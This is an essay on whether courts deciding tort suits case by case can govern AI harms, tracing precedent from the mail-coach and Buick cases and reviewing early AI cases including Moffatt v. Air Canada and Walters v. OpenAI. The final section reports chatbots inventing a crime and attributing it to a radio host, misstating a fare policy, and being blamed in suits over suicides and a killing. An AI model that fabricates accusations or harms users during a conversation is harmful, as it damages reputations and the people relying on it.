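# Common-Law Precedent as a Way to Govern AI Harms

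## How courts turn single disputes into general rules

Common law is law that courts make through their decisions, as opposed to statutes, which legislatures pass. It began in the English royal courts after the Norman Conquest of 1066 and spread with the British Empire, and the United States, Canada, India and Australia all use it today. A common-law court settles the dispute in front of it and gives its reasons. Later courts treat that decision as a precedent, which they must follow or at least take into account. Judges in civil-law countries such as France work mainly from written codes and give earlier rulings less formal weight.

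Some scholars and policymakers want courts to govern the harms of artificial intelligence mainly by this method, which is called case-by-case liability. People hurt by an AI system would sue the company behind it, courts would decide the suits one at a time, and the decisions would gradually add up to rules for the industry. Whether this can work for AI depends first on ordinary legal rules about what a person can sue for and how one court's decision affects later cases.

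### Tort, negligence and product liability

Most lawsuits over injuries are tort suits. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Judges rather than legislatures developed most of the basic principles of tort law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law, so there are some fifty versions, similar in outline but with differences that can decide a case.

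The most familiar tort is negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The person who sues, the plaintiff, must prove four things against the defendant: duty, breach, damage and causation. A plaintiff who fails to prove any of them loses, however badly the defendant behaved. Suppose a driver looks at a phone and hits a cyclist. The driver owed other road users a duty of reasonable care and breached it by looking at the phone. The cyclist must also have suffered damage of a kind that courts recognise, such as a broken leg or a wrecked bicycle. Courts are more reluctant when the only loss is money, such as a shop's missed sales. Finally, the breach must have caused the damage. This means that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated an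 injury of that sort.

Product liability is the liability of makers and sellers for injuries that defective products cause. A plaintiff can sue for negligence, but most American states now also allow strict-liability claims, which do not require proof that the seller was careless. The plaintiff must show only that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, explains that negligence concerns the defendant's conduct, while strict liability concerns the product. A company that tests its ladders carefully can therefore win on negligence and lose on strict liability over the same broken ladder.

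### Which decisions bind which courts

Only the holding of a judge's opinion, meaning the reason necessary to the decision, can be binding precedent. Remarks that the court could have left out and still reached the same result are called dicta. A later judge whose preferred outcome conflicts with an earlier decision can follow that decision or distinguish it, which means showing that the facts of the new case differ in a way that mattered to the earlier court's reasoning.

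Nobody labels the holding, and one decision will usually support both a narrow and a broad version of it. Suppose a court makes a supplier pay a stranger who fell ill from poison the supplier had mislabelled. That might be a rule about poison, about dangerous goods, or about carelessness by anyone who sells things. Later courts, rather than the one that decided the case, choose among these versions one dispute at a time, which is most of what people mean when they say that the common law "develops".

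Whether a decision binds a later court depends on the court hierarchy. In the United States, a court must follow the decisions of higher courts that cover its territory, according to *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025), a guide for law students at Georgetown University. Those decisions are binding authority. Any other decision is persuasive authority, which the court may follow if it finds the reasoning convincing. The federal system has 94 district courts, where trials take place, then 12 regional courts of appeals, and above them the Supreme Court. A district judge in North Carolina must follow the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit but can disagree with the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio. A court of appeals also normally follows its own earlier rulings. To overturn one, it needs a better reason than thinking the ruling was wrong, and judges consider factors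 such as whether the rule has proved workable and how much people have relied on it.

Each state has its own court system, and for tort law these systems matter more than the federal courts do. Each state's highest court is the final authority on that state's tort law. A federal court hearing a tort suit generally has to apply state law, and if the state's courts have not yet answered a question, the federal judge has to predict how they would answer it.

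Trial courts sit at the bottom, so their rulings bind no other court. In a footnote to *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), the US Supreme Court noted that a federal district judge's decision does not bind even the same judge in a different case. This seems sensible, because *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, a statistical study, counts 678 authorised district judgeships, and otherwise the first judge to face a question would settle it for all the rest. The result is awkward for a new technology, though, because almost all the early rulings come from trial judges and so are persuasive rather than binding. One example is the 2025 *Garcia* ruling, in which a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead.

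### A lawsuit from complaint to appeal

An injured person starts a suit by filing a complaint, which sets out what happened and which torts it amounts to. The complaint is usually public, but it contains only the plaintiff's account. The defendant's standard reply is a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case early because the alleged facts, even if true, give no legal claim. If the judge grants the motion, that can end the suit, and the judge may issue a written ruling on the law. Because the judge assumes the alleged facts are true at this stage, denying the motion shows only that such a claim is possible, not that the plaintiff has proved it.

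The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence such as internal documents, test results and sworn answers to the other side's questions. Outsiders would learn the most about how a company behaved from this stage, but it leaves the smallest public record. The material mostly stays with the parties' lawyers, and judges write little about it. Hoffman, Izenman and Lidicker (2007), in *Docketology, District Courts, and Doctrine*, used data on a thousand cases in four jurisdictions to estimate that a judge is three times more likely to write an opinion on a summary judgment motion than on a discovery motion, other things being equal. They also found that judges write less in tort cases, which makes it harder to learn tort law from trial courts.

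Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial. After discovery, either side can argue that the evidence leaves no important fact in real dispute, so the judge can decide by applying the law. A written opinion at this stage is often the most useful thing a trial court produces for outsiders, because the judge has to apply a legal standard to actual evidence.

If the claim survives, it goes to trial, usually before a jury in American tort suits. The jury decides who wins and how much they receive, usually without giving reasons. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963), a California Supreme Court case about a home workshop tool, the jury had awarded $65,000 on two alternative theories, negligence and broken promises in the sales brochure. The manufacturer complained on appeal that nobody could tell which theory the jury had accepted, and the court did not dispute this. Other manufacturers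 could not have learned from the verdict what to do differently.

The loser can appeal. The appeal court does not hear the witnesses again but decides whether the trial judge got the law wrong, normally in a written opinion. Few suits get that far, since most end earlier in a settlement (an agreement that closes the case without a judgment) or on a procedural point. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* reports that federal district courts decide 6.9 times as many cases as the courts of appeals and about 3,000 times as many as the Supreme Court, most of them without a written opinion and rarely after a trial. *Decision Making*, an open textbook chapter, cites older studies in which only about 10 percent of district court decisions were published.

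Supporters of case-by-case liability value the public record of precedent, sometimes called the audit trail of case law. It consists of published, reasoned decisions from which others can learn what the law requires. To serve this purpose fully, a document must be one that people can find and read, and some later court must have a duty to follow it. It must also give reasons, because without them nobody can tell how it applies to slightly different facts.

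| Item | Published? | Reasoned? | Binding on later courts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appellate opinion | Usually | Yes | Usually, on lower courts in its territory |
| Trial judge's order | In the court file; few reach the law reports | Sometimes | No |
| Jury verdict | In the court file | No | No, it settles the matter between the parties |
| Settlement | Often confidential | No | No, it is a contract between the parties |
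| Regulator's guideline | Yes | Usually | No, though a judge may find it persuasive |

Only the appellate opinion passes all three tests, and not every appellate ruling does. In the Seventh Circuit's *David Shelby v. M. Gelios, et al* (2010) the judges remarked that a district judge's decision is not authoritative even within its own district, and they did so in a ruling that they had themselves marked as non-precedential. The guideline does better than one might expect. It is public, it usually explains itself, and a regulator can issue it before anyone gets hurt. What it lacks is force: a company that ignores a guideline has not, for that reason alone, broken the law. (A regulation proper, which an agency issues under powers from a statute, does bind.)

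### From the mail coach to the power tool

The textbook example of a rule changing through precedent is whether the maker of a defective product owes anything to an injured person who did not buy it directly from them.

In August 1840 a mail coach broke down on the road from Hartford, in Cheshire, to Holyhead, throwing its driver, Winterbottom, from his seat and laming him for life. Wright had a contract with the Postmaster-General to supply the coach and keep it in repair. Other contractors supplied the horses and employed Winterbottom. Wright's counsel argued that the claim failed, whatever the coach's condition, because Winterbottom had no contract with Wright (lawyers say no "privity of contract"). In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), the Court of Exchequer agreed. The case ended on what would now be a motion to dismiss, so no court heard evidence on whether Wright had neglected the coach.

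The judges worried that liability would have no stopping point. Lord Abinger foresaw "an infinity of actions". Baron Alderson thought that if courts went one step past the parties to the contract there was "no reason why we should not go fifty". Abinger also counted it against Winterbottom that nobody had won such a case before. Claims about new technologies tend to meet the same argument, since judges who reason from past decisions are apt to count the lack of one against the claim. Baron Rolfe admitted that the result was hard on the driver but thought this should not influence the court.

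Ten years later the question came up in New York. Winchester, a dealer in medicinal extracts, had sold a jar of belladonna, a deadly poison, labeled as dandelion. The jar went to a druggist, Aspinwall, and then to a Dr Foord in Cazenovia, whose shop supplied some of the contents to the husband of Mary Ann Thomas. Her physician had prescribed dandelion. For a short time her life seemed in great danger. A jury awarded $800 in December 1849, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Thomas v. Winchester, 1852*, and Winchester appealed, arguing that he had never dealt with the Thomases.

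Chief Judge Ruggles, writing for the New York Court of Appeals in *Thomas v Winchester* (1852), could have rejected the English decision, which was only persuasive in New York. Instead he distinguished it, keeping its rule but adding an exception. He wrote that a man who builds a wagon badly still owes nothing to a stranger who hires it. But mislabelled poison puts life in imminent danger, and because Winchester sold to dealers, who would not take it themselves, the victim was almost certain to be someone who got it later.

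New York's courts spent the next six decades deciding which other products were like poison. They ruled that a balance wheel on a circular saw and a steam boiler were not, but in 1882 they ruled that a painters' scaffold was. They later added bottles of aerated water and a restaurant's exploding coffee urn, by which point the category looked rather strange.

Then Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer. One wheel had spokes of bad wood, which crumbled, and the collapse threw him out of the car. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer and had not tested it. A jury found for MacPherson, the state's intermediate court affirmed in January 1914, and Buick appealed again.

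Judge Benjamin Cardozo's opinion in the New York Court of Appeals' *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916) shows how a judge can change a rule while claiming to apply it. Cardozo read the poison case as one instance of a broader principle, that a seller who can foresee danger to life has a duty to avoid it. He cited the scaffold and the urn, which are harmless unless somebody makes them badly, as proof that the courts had already extended the duty beyond poison. He concluded that if a thing is reasonably certain to endanger life when carelessly made, and the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again, the maker must take care, whether or not there is a contract. A three-seat car built to do fifty miles an hour plainly qualified, and the dealer, the only person with a contract, was the person least likely to ride in it. Ruggles's remark about wagons supported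 the opposite result, but it was a dictum, and Cardozo allowed that some of the old illustrations might no longer hold. He left open whether the firm that made the wheel would owe the same duty, because the case did not raise that question.

Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented. He argued that at the car's speed of eight miles an hour, a bad wheel was no more dangerous on a Buick than on a horse-drawn carriage, whose builder owed no duty to strangers. A federal appeals court had rejected an almost identical claim against Cadillac a year earlier. That decision did not bind New York, and Cardozo acknowledged it but declined to follow it. Bartlett thought that if the rule was out of date, the legislature should change it. He seems to have had the stronger argument about the old cases. The legal historian G. Edward White, quoted in Van Detta's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026), described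 Cardozo as "innovating in the guise of following precedent". People still disagree about whether judges or legislators should make such changes.

The general rule first changed in 1916, after 74 years, and only in New York. Until then, an injured stranger could win only by fitting the case into the exception. New York's intermediate courts misread Cardozo's decision for decades, partly, Van Detta argues, because he had played down how much he was changing. The decision also served as persuasive authority abroad, where Lord Atkin drew on it in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the case that ended the old rule in Britain. Massachusetts dropped the rule in 1946, in a suit over perfume that burned a woman's face, and Mississippi did so only in 1966. Federal judges had been predicting since 1957 that Mississippi would drop it, but the state's high court refused to do so as late as 1962. For several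 years, the law on a Mississippi injury could therefore depend on whether the plaintiff sued in state or federal court.

Scholars disagree about how much the old rule mattered in practice. Alexandra Lahav, a law professor, argued in 2023 that the lack of a contract blocked fewer suits than the traditional story suggests. Van Detta thinks this is not entirely accurate, partly because trial courts' dismissals from the period are mostly unpublished and now very hard to find. If so, historians cannot fully settle how the rule worked.

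The last step removed the need to prove carelessness. In 1955 William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe. Two years later, a piece of wood he was shaping on the lathe flew out and hit him on the forehead. His experts testified that the machine's set screws were inadequate, so normal vibration let the wood work loose. The manufacturer's main defence was that he had waited too long, about ten and a half months, to give the notice that California's sales statute required for a breach of warranty (a seller's promise about the goods).

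Justice Roger Traynor, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court of California, thought the notice rule suited merchants but was unfair to injured consumers. Some lower courts had assumed that it applied to consumers too, but they had never considered the point, so he held that their decisions were no authority on it. More importantly, he held that Greenman did not need a warranty. A manufacturer that markets an article knowing that buyers will not inspect it is strictly liable when a defect injures someone. Like Cardozo, Traynor presented this as something courts had been doing for some time, and he cited cases about grinding wheels, a vaccine and hair dye in which they had reached the same result by finding implied promises. MacPherson had needed evidence that an inspection would have revealed the bad wood, but Greenman only had to show that a defect had injured him. The court soon applied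 the rule to a Ford, holding that strict liability covers defects whatever their source, so a carmaker could no longer escape liability by blaming a supplier.

Other states followed, this time within years rather than decades. Starting in the 1980s, many state legislatures passed laws limiting what injured people could recover, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014).

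## The case for governing AI through court decisions

The history of product liability supports the case for letting courts govern AI. Judges developed that law through cases about products ranging from mail coaches to home workshop lathes, and they didn't need a legislature to anticipate lathes.

Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that lawmakers should leave AI largely to the courts. He thinks long-standing rules on tort, contract and fraud can handle whatever AI companies build, so new statutes should be few, modest and general. He makes several independent claims: that existing law already covers AI, that nobody can know enough to legislate well about it, and that statutes tend to favour the biggest companies and then go out of date. Economists have added another, that case law tends to improve with age.

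### Whether existing law already covers AI

Tort liability depends mostly on what a defendant did to someone and little on the tool. A robber with a 3D-printed gun commits the same torts as a robber with a sword. Dickinson considers a harder example, a chatbot that invents a crime and attributes it to a real person. Nobody at the company wrote the words, but defamation, which means publishing a false statement that damages somebody's reputation, has never required the defendant to be the author. In 1983 a Georgia appeals court dealt with a phone book that had, presumably by accident, changed a car repair shop's slogan from "Get it in gear" to "Get it in rear". Following the law professor Eugene Volokh, Dickinson concludes that a chatbot company is liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if the company learned of it, could have corrected it and kept publishing it.

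Physical accidents give him more trouble. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that is not there and hits another car. The cause might be a coding decision, the training data, or several subsystems interacting in a way nobody predicted, and the injured driver may be unable to show that anyone was careless. Dickinson replies that courts have plenty of options:

- They could leave the loss where it fell and let people insure themselves. He cites the legal scholar Anat Lior, who has proposed private insurance as an alternative to regulation in some contexts.
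- They could apply strict liability, as courts already do to products that come off the production line with a flaw.
- They could use *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that presumes carelessness when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through carelessness. The company would then have to prove that it took care.
- They could adopt a standard that Mihailis Diamantis proposed in 2025, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of everyone, human or machine, who does the same task.

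All of these have some support in case law or scholarship, but they lead to opposite results. If courts leave the loss where it fell, the injured driver gets nothing, while under strict liability she wins without having to explain what the software did wrong. Dickinson says he is not arguing for any of them. That is fair for a scholar, but a company deciding this year how much testing to pay for needs to know which one a court will choose. He shows that a judge could build an answer from existing law. New statutes would be unnecessary if existing law also told people what to do now, but he does not show that it does.

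In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale, defends negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models. These are large general-purpose models that developers train on much of the text on the internet and then adapt into chatbots, programming tools and agents. He favors negligence because it is the most general and flexible tort and these models are used in almost every area of life. Most earlier scholars of AI liability wanted courts to use something other than negligence.

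Ramakrishnan argues partly from the benefits that a developer cannot charge for. If a researcher finds a drug with a model's help, most of the gain goes to patients who never pay the developer. Strict liability makes the developer pay for the injuries its model causes but doesn't credit it for these benefits, so it might make a useful model unprofitable. Under negligence, a court asks whether the precautions were reasonable, and it can count benefits to outsiders. Ramakrishnan also finds that product liability fits some of the riskiest conduct badly, because it concerns the sale of products, while a developer may use a model only inside the company or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. Negligence covers careless conduct whether or not there was a sale.

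Ramakrishnan agrees with Dickinson that the old law is useful, but not that it is enough. He wants courts to widen the duty of care, so that people can sue over purely financial or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. He also wants them to make breach easier to prove when a model malfunctions. He thinks liability can discourage developers from investigating their own models' risks, and he also calls for regulation in advance.

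In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue against a single liability regime for all AI. They reject treating all AI as a product, treating all of it as a service, or giving all of it the immunity that internet platforms have for their users' posts under a 1996 statute known as Section 230. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or a scheme created by a legislature, depending on the setting. They think the "black box" problem, that nobody can see how an AI system reached its output, is less of an obstacle to tort claims than many scholars believe, because courts can judge whether the company acted reasonably or whether the design was defective without knowing what went on inside the system.

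This seems right, and it is fairly close to the view of Dickinson, who accepts that several schemes might have a role. But it gives courts much more to do. As Abraham and Sharkey point out, tort law has moved over centuries from a patchwork of special rules towards something close to one standard of care, and they are asking judges to partly reverse that. Before a court can say what a company should have done, it has to decide which regime applies, and the courts of some fifty states will each decide that separately. One of the options on Abraham and Sharkey's list also requires legislation.

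### What legislators and judges can know

The argument that legislators know too little comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In essays of 1937 and 1945, he argued that the knowledge an economy runs on exists only in fragments scattered among individuals. A central planner could not collect it even in principle, he argued, because much of it is tied to particular times and places. Dickinson adds that people often do not know their own preferences until they have to choose. He gives the example of fire insurance for his new house, where nobody, including him, knew how much cover he wanted until he bought it.

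Dickinson then applies this to self-driving cars. To write a good statute, legislators would need to understand sensors and software, how much risk people in different towns will accept for convenience, and how local roads and weather affect the cars. He doubts they would get even the science right. Researchers have studied moderate drinking for at least a century and still disagree about whether it is bad for you, so he sees little hope for wise laws about AI tools that are a few years old. A legislature that guesses anyway turns its guess into a rule and punishes everyone who departs from it.

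Courts rule after something has happened, so they have actual facts to work with. Legislators often misjudge how people will use their laws. *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (Rachlinski, 2006) gives the example of RICO, a federal statute that Congress wrote to fight the mafia but that private plaintiffs have since used against tobacco companies and anti-abortion protesters. Congress meant the alternative minimum tax for a small number of wealthy people who were avoiding tax, but it grew into a major source of revenue.

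Hayek's argument does not obviously favour judges. When an appeal court announces a binding rule, a few people decide for everyone in their territory after studying a single dispute. The best reply on Dickinson's behalf is that most common-law rules are loose standards such as "reasonable care". Each company can use what it knows about its own product, and a court checks the result only if somebody gets hurt. This is an advantage over a statute that dictates, say, a particular testing procedure. But legislatures can write loose standards too. The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce, and Dickinson himself relies on it to argue that existing law can deal with websites designed to trick people into purchases. Hayek's argument is therefore a reason to prefer general standards to detailed rules, whether judges or legislatures write them.

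### Lobbying and outdated statutes

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. This happens because companies have a stronger incentive to lobby than the public does. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million a year to five companies and costs 300 million people 40 cents each. The public loses $120 million, more than the companies gain, but each company has $20 million at stake, while a person losing 40 cents has little reason to lobby against the rule. Dickinson thinks AI is especially prone to this because officials depend on the companies for technical knowledge. A large company can present its own internal practices as the responsible standard, knowing that smaller rivals will struggle to meet it.

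Dickinson's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy property developer was funding a ballot measure on privacy. Legislators feared that voters would approve it, so they rushed through their own bill. Industry lobbyists helped soften its wording, and large companies could absorb the cost of complying more easily than small ones. But Dickinson admits that the act meaningfully expanded users' rights and led other jurisdictions to consider similar laws. This makes it an odd example for his purpose, because he compares the act with what voters might have had. The alternative he recommends is leaving privacy to general law, which gave users fewer rights than the act did.

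Statutes can go out of date. Dickinson gives the example of passenger lifts, which frightened people in the nineteenth century much as AI does now. Many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating a lift that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute, and a 1919 New York law barred women from operating lifts before seven in the morning. Agencies can in theory update their rules, but rule-making has become so slow and open to legal challenge that they often avoid it, a problem scholars call ossification.

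The lift example is less one-sided than he suggests. A 1905 legal treatise that he cites also records statutes requiring safety clutches and automatic doors, and those requirements have held up rather well. Judges who have to follow precedent can also be as slow as any agency to update a rule. In 1895 a Wisconsin court refused to class lifts as imminently dangerous and dismissed an injured person's claim under the mail-coach rule, which was already 53 years old.

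Relying on courts does not keep lobbyists away either. Rachlinski observes that no court has ever set a fixed cap on tort liability, whereas state legislatures commonly do, and he attributes the difference partly to political pressure. This supports Dickinson's view that judges are better insulated from that pressure, but an industry that loses in court can still ask the legislature for a cap.

### Why case law might improve by itself

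In 1744 the future Lord Mansfield said that the common law "works itself pure". Since the 1970s economists have tried to explain how this could happen without assuming that judges are wise. They usually ask whether a rule is efficient, meaning that it minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions. For example, a rule is inefficient if it makes a victim bear a loss that the manufacturer could have prevented at a tenth of the cost.

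George Priest, in *The Common Law Process and the Selection of Efficient Rules* (1977), based his argument on how parties decide whether to settle or go to court. Inefficient rules cause larger losses, which raises the stakes of a dispute and makes the parties more likely to go to court. Judges therefore reconsider inefficient rules more often than efficient ones. Suppose that each year 10 percent of inefficient rules and 5 percent of efficient ones come before a court, and that judges choose between an efficient and an inefficient rule by tossing a coin. Each year, 5 percent of the inefficient rules become efficient and 2.5 percent of the efficient rules become inefficient. These changes balance when there are twice as many efficient rules as inefficient ones, so two-thirds of the rules end up efficient even though no judge was trying to make them so.

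The argument in Paul Rubin's *Why Is the Common Law Efficient?*, also from 1977, depends on whether the parties expect to face the same legal question again. Suppose companies that sell diagnostic software to hospitals could spend $1 million a year to prevent errors that cost the hospitals $3 million a year, but the law leaves the loss with the hospitals. Overturning the rule is worth $3 million a year to the hospitals, and keeping it is worth only $1 million a year to the companies, so the hospitals will keep bringing cases until they win. After that, the companies have less to gain from reversing the new rule than the hospitals have from defending it, and the litigation dies down.

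Rubin's model predicts efficient law only if both sides have a lasting interest in the rule. If just one side does, it implies that the law will drift in that side's favour, whether or not the result is efficient. If neither does, there is no pressure on the law to change. This is a problem for supporters of case-by-case liability for AI, because a chatbot company expects to be in court over its product for years, while a bereaved parent has one lawsuit. Unless plaintiffs' lawyers or campaign groups who bring many such suits supply the missing long-term interest, the model implies that the law might come to suit AI companies. Rubin suggested in 1982 that the link between the common law and efficiency might owe more to history than to the common-law method.

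In *The Evolution of Common Law* (2007), Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer model appeal judges who are biased, some towards plaintiffs and some towards defendants. These judges cannot throw out a precedent but can distinguish it by adding a fact that the earlier court ignored. This takes effort, so a judge does it only when the old rule is far enough from the judge's own preference. For example, a court might make chatbot companies liable for self-harm only when the user was a child. A later judge who is hostile to the companies could add a second question, whether the conversation contained clear signs of danger. The judge may set the test for "clear signs" too low, but the new rule takes account of something that matters. In the model, such changes improve the law on average, because the rule becomes more precise and opposing biases tend to cancel out. Gennaioli and Shleifer called this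 the Cardozo theorem, after the judge in the Buick case.

Under the theorem, the law improves on average, but it becomes fully efficient only under very demanding conditions. The theorem requires judges who disagree with each other, because judges who all share the original rule's bias have no reason to change it. The model also assumes that courts get the facts right and that new cases keep arriving. In a companion paper, *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (2007), Gennaioli and Shleifer found that when judges can replace precedents outright, the law becomes unstable and rarely settles on the efficient rule, even if inefficient rules attract more lawsuits.

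The old rule on defective products changed roughly as these models predict. New Yorkers kept suing, and judges kept adjusting the exceptions until they replaced the rule. But this took 64 years, from the poison case to the Buick case, and ChatGPT is only four years old. All three models predict the direction of change but not its speed.

### When the case in front of the judge misleads

This argument assumes that deciding one case teaches a judge something about others. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought it a merit of the common law that it decides the case first and works out the principle afterwards. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), argues that this may be a defect. A judge who announces a rule makes policy for a whole class of future disputes and so needs a fair picture of that class, but the judge sees one dispute in great detail, with the people involved in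 the courtroom.

Schauer draws on psychologists' work showing that people judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind (the availability heuristic), so those who have just been through a hurricane overestimate the chance of another. People also cling to the first example they meet, and they notice in later examples whatever stood out in the first. Judges must decide the case in front of them and want to decide it justly, so the easiest course is to announce whatever rule produces the right result in that case.

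In one of Schauer's examples, *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the US Supreme Court had to decide how strictly trial judges should screen expert witnesses. The expert in that case proposed to testify that a tyre had failed because of a defect, rather than its baldness or a series of bad repairs. Schauer thinks it unsurprising that the Court wrote a rule suited to bogus experts, without data on how many experts are bogus. That rule now applies to engineers who testify about AI systems in federal courts.

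The distortion can make a rule too strict or too lenient. If the first appeal over a chatbot concerns a child who died, the judges may write a rule that is too strict for chatbots that help with homework. They may write one that is too lenient for everybody if the case concerns an adult who spent a week tricking the chatbot into insulting him. Schauer concedes that his examples may be untypical and offers them only as proof that the problem exists.

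Schauer also doubts that later cases will correct bad precedents. People tend to litigate when both sides think they might win, so once a court has settled a question clearly, even if wrongly, most disputes under that rule settle or never start. A plaintiff with a $1 million claim and a 2 percent chance of overturning the precedent has an expected gain of $20,000, which is less than an appeal costs. In Priest's model, by contrast, bad rules attract lawsuits because more money is at stake. (Priest later helped develop the theory that Schauer relies on.) Which effect is stronger probably depends on how clear the bad precedent is, since vague precedents attract more challenges. A clear one can survive for a long time unless someone with many future cases thinks a challenge is worth funding. Courts may also wrongly change a rule that works 99 percent of the time because they see only the other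 1 percent.

Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010), in *The Trouble with Cases*, use a ban on mobile phones while driving to show how much a court would need to know. A careful policymaker would ask how many drivers have phones, how they use them, how many accidents result, and how all of this would change under different rules. An appeal court hearing about one crash learns almost none of this. It has no staff to investigate, and the two sides have little reason to tell it about anyone else's accidents. Schauer and Zeckhauser acknowledge that legislators can have the same problem, since much legislation also starts from one shocking story, as Megan's Law did after the murder of a seven-year-old girl. But a legislature can choose to look at the whole range of cases, while a court has to decide the one before it.

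Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), accepts the main point but thinks ordinary legal habits partly correct the problem. A judge looking for precedents reads about other people's disputes and may discover that a rule that seems harsh today worked well for somebody else. Looking for analogies also widens the judge's view. When two Kentucky landowners disputed a cave in 1929, the useful question was whether the surface owner should own what lay beneath, as was already the case with minerals. Analogies also tend to keep new rules narrow, so mistakes do less damage. Sherwin admits that the correction depends on judges following these habits without thinking too hard about them, since neither is easy to defend on purely rational grounds.

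Precedent gives judges less help than usual with AI, because there are few earlier AI cases and they must draw analogies to other technologies. Sympathy can affect which analogy looks right. Rachlinski describes an experiment in which Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked people whether somebody should be liable for a defamatory post on an internet bulletin board, which depended partly on whether such a board is like a newspaper. Some participants read that the defendant was a good person and others that he was a bad one. This changed both their verdicts and their opinions on whether a bulletin board resembles a newspaper. If judges react in the same way, their view of whether a chatbot is more like a product or a speaker could depend on how much they pity the plaintiff.

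Rachlinski nevertheless thinks that neither courts nor legislatures are better at making law in general. Judges see one case at a time and are bad at trade-offs, but they are more likely to arrive at simple rules. Courts also cannot take up an issue until somebody sues, so a passing scare may be over before any judge has to rule on it, whereas a legislature can act on it at once. This delay is perhaps the best answer supporters of courts could give to Schauer about AI, since some fears about AI will turn out to be unfounded.

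Schauer advises judges to decide early cases narrowly and to hold back from general rules until they have seen a good number of disputes. This is sensible, but other companies would learn less from narrow rulings in the first ten chatbot cases, and teaching other companies is much of the reason for wanting case law to govern AI.

### What the argument depends on

Even a reader who sides with Dickinson on most of these points has to assume four things about AI lawsuits.

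The case for precedent depends on disputes reaching reasoned judgments. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, judges refine rules that earlier judges wrote down, and in Sherwin's account, reading earlier opinions makes judges less biased. Priest's and Rubin's arguments require bad rules to lead to court rulings, and settled disputes produce no rulings.

Dickinson is comfortable with the rule that an injured person who cannot prove a wrong recovers nothing. The rule is defensible as fairness between two parties, but it leaves a gap in governing an industry. A company that caused an injury pays nothing when the victim cannot prove it, and other companies learn that they need not worry about liability.

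To sue, a victim must also know about the harm, and the harm must be large enough to justify hiring a lawyer. For the law to improve in the way Rubin described, someone on the victims' side must care about future cases as well as the current one.

Finally, early mistakes have to be bearable, because every mechanism here works by trial and error, and some people suffer under a worse rule before courts reach a better one. The mail-coach rule was hard on the people whose claims it barred, but a broken wheel hurts only a few people at a time, and courts always had another case in which to improve the rule.

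## What courts have decided about AI harms so far

There are still few enough AI cases to check one by one whether they reach reasoned judgments. By December 2026 people had sued over suicides and a killing that they blamed on chatbots, and over chatbots' invented accusations and bad travel advice. Judges have let most of the best-known suits go ahead, but few have reached a ruling that explains why a company was or was not liable. The two clearest examples of such rulings concern an air fare and a radio host's reputation.

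### Two decisions about false answers

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles small claims.

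In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to trust it less than the rest of the site. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement on which somebody reasonably relied) and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The published reasoning is hard to fault, but the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts or the tribunal itself in later cases. The case also did not involve whoever built the chatbot, so it offers little guidance on the liability of AI model developers.

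The defendant in *Walters v. OpenAI* was an AI developer. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrote that Mark Walters, a radio host with no part in the suit, had embezzled the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. OpenAI moved to dismiss the case, arguing that Riehl knew the answer was false and that the terms of use warn about invented facts, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). The judge denied the motion in January 2024, and the case went to discovery.

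In May 2025 the judge granted OpenAI summary judgment on several separate grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link he sent, and he worked out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false.
- Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it knew of the falsehood or recklessly ignored the risk, as a public figure has to prove. The judge did not accept that releasing a system known to make mistakes is careless in itself.
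- Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

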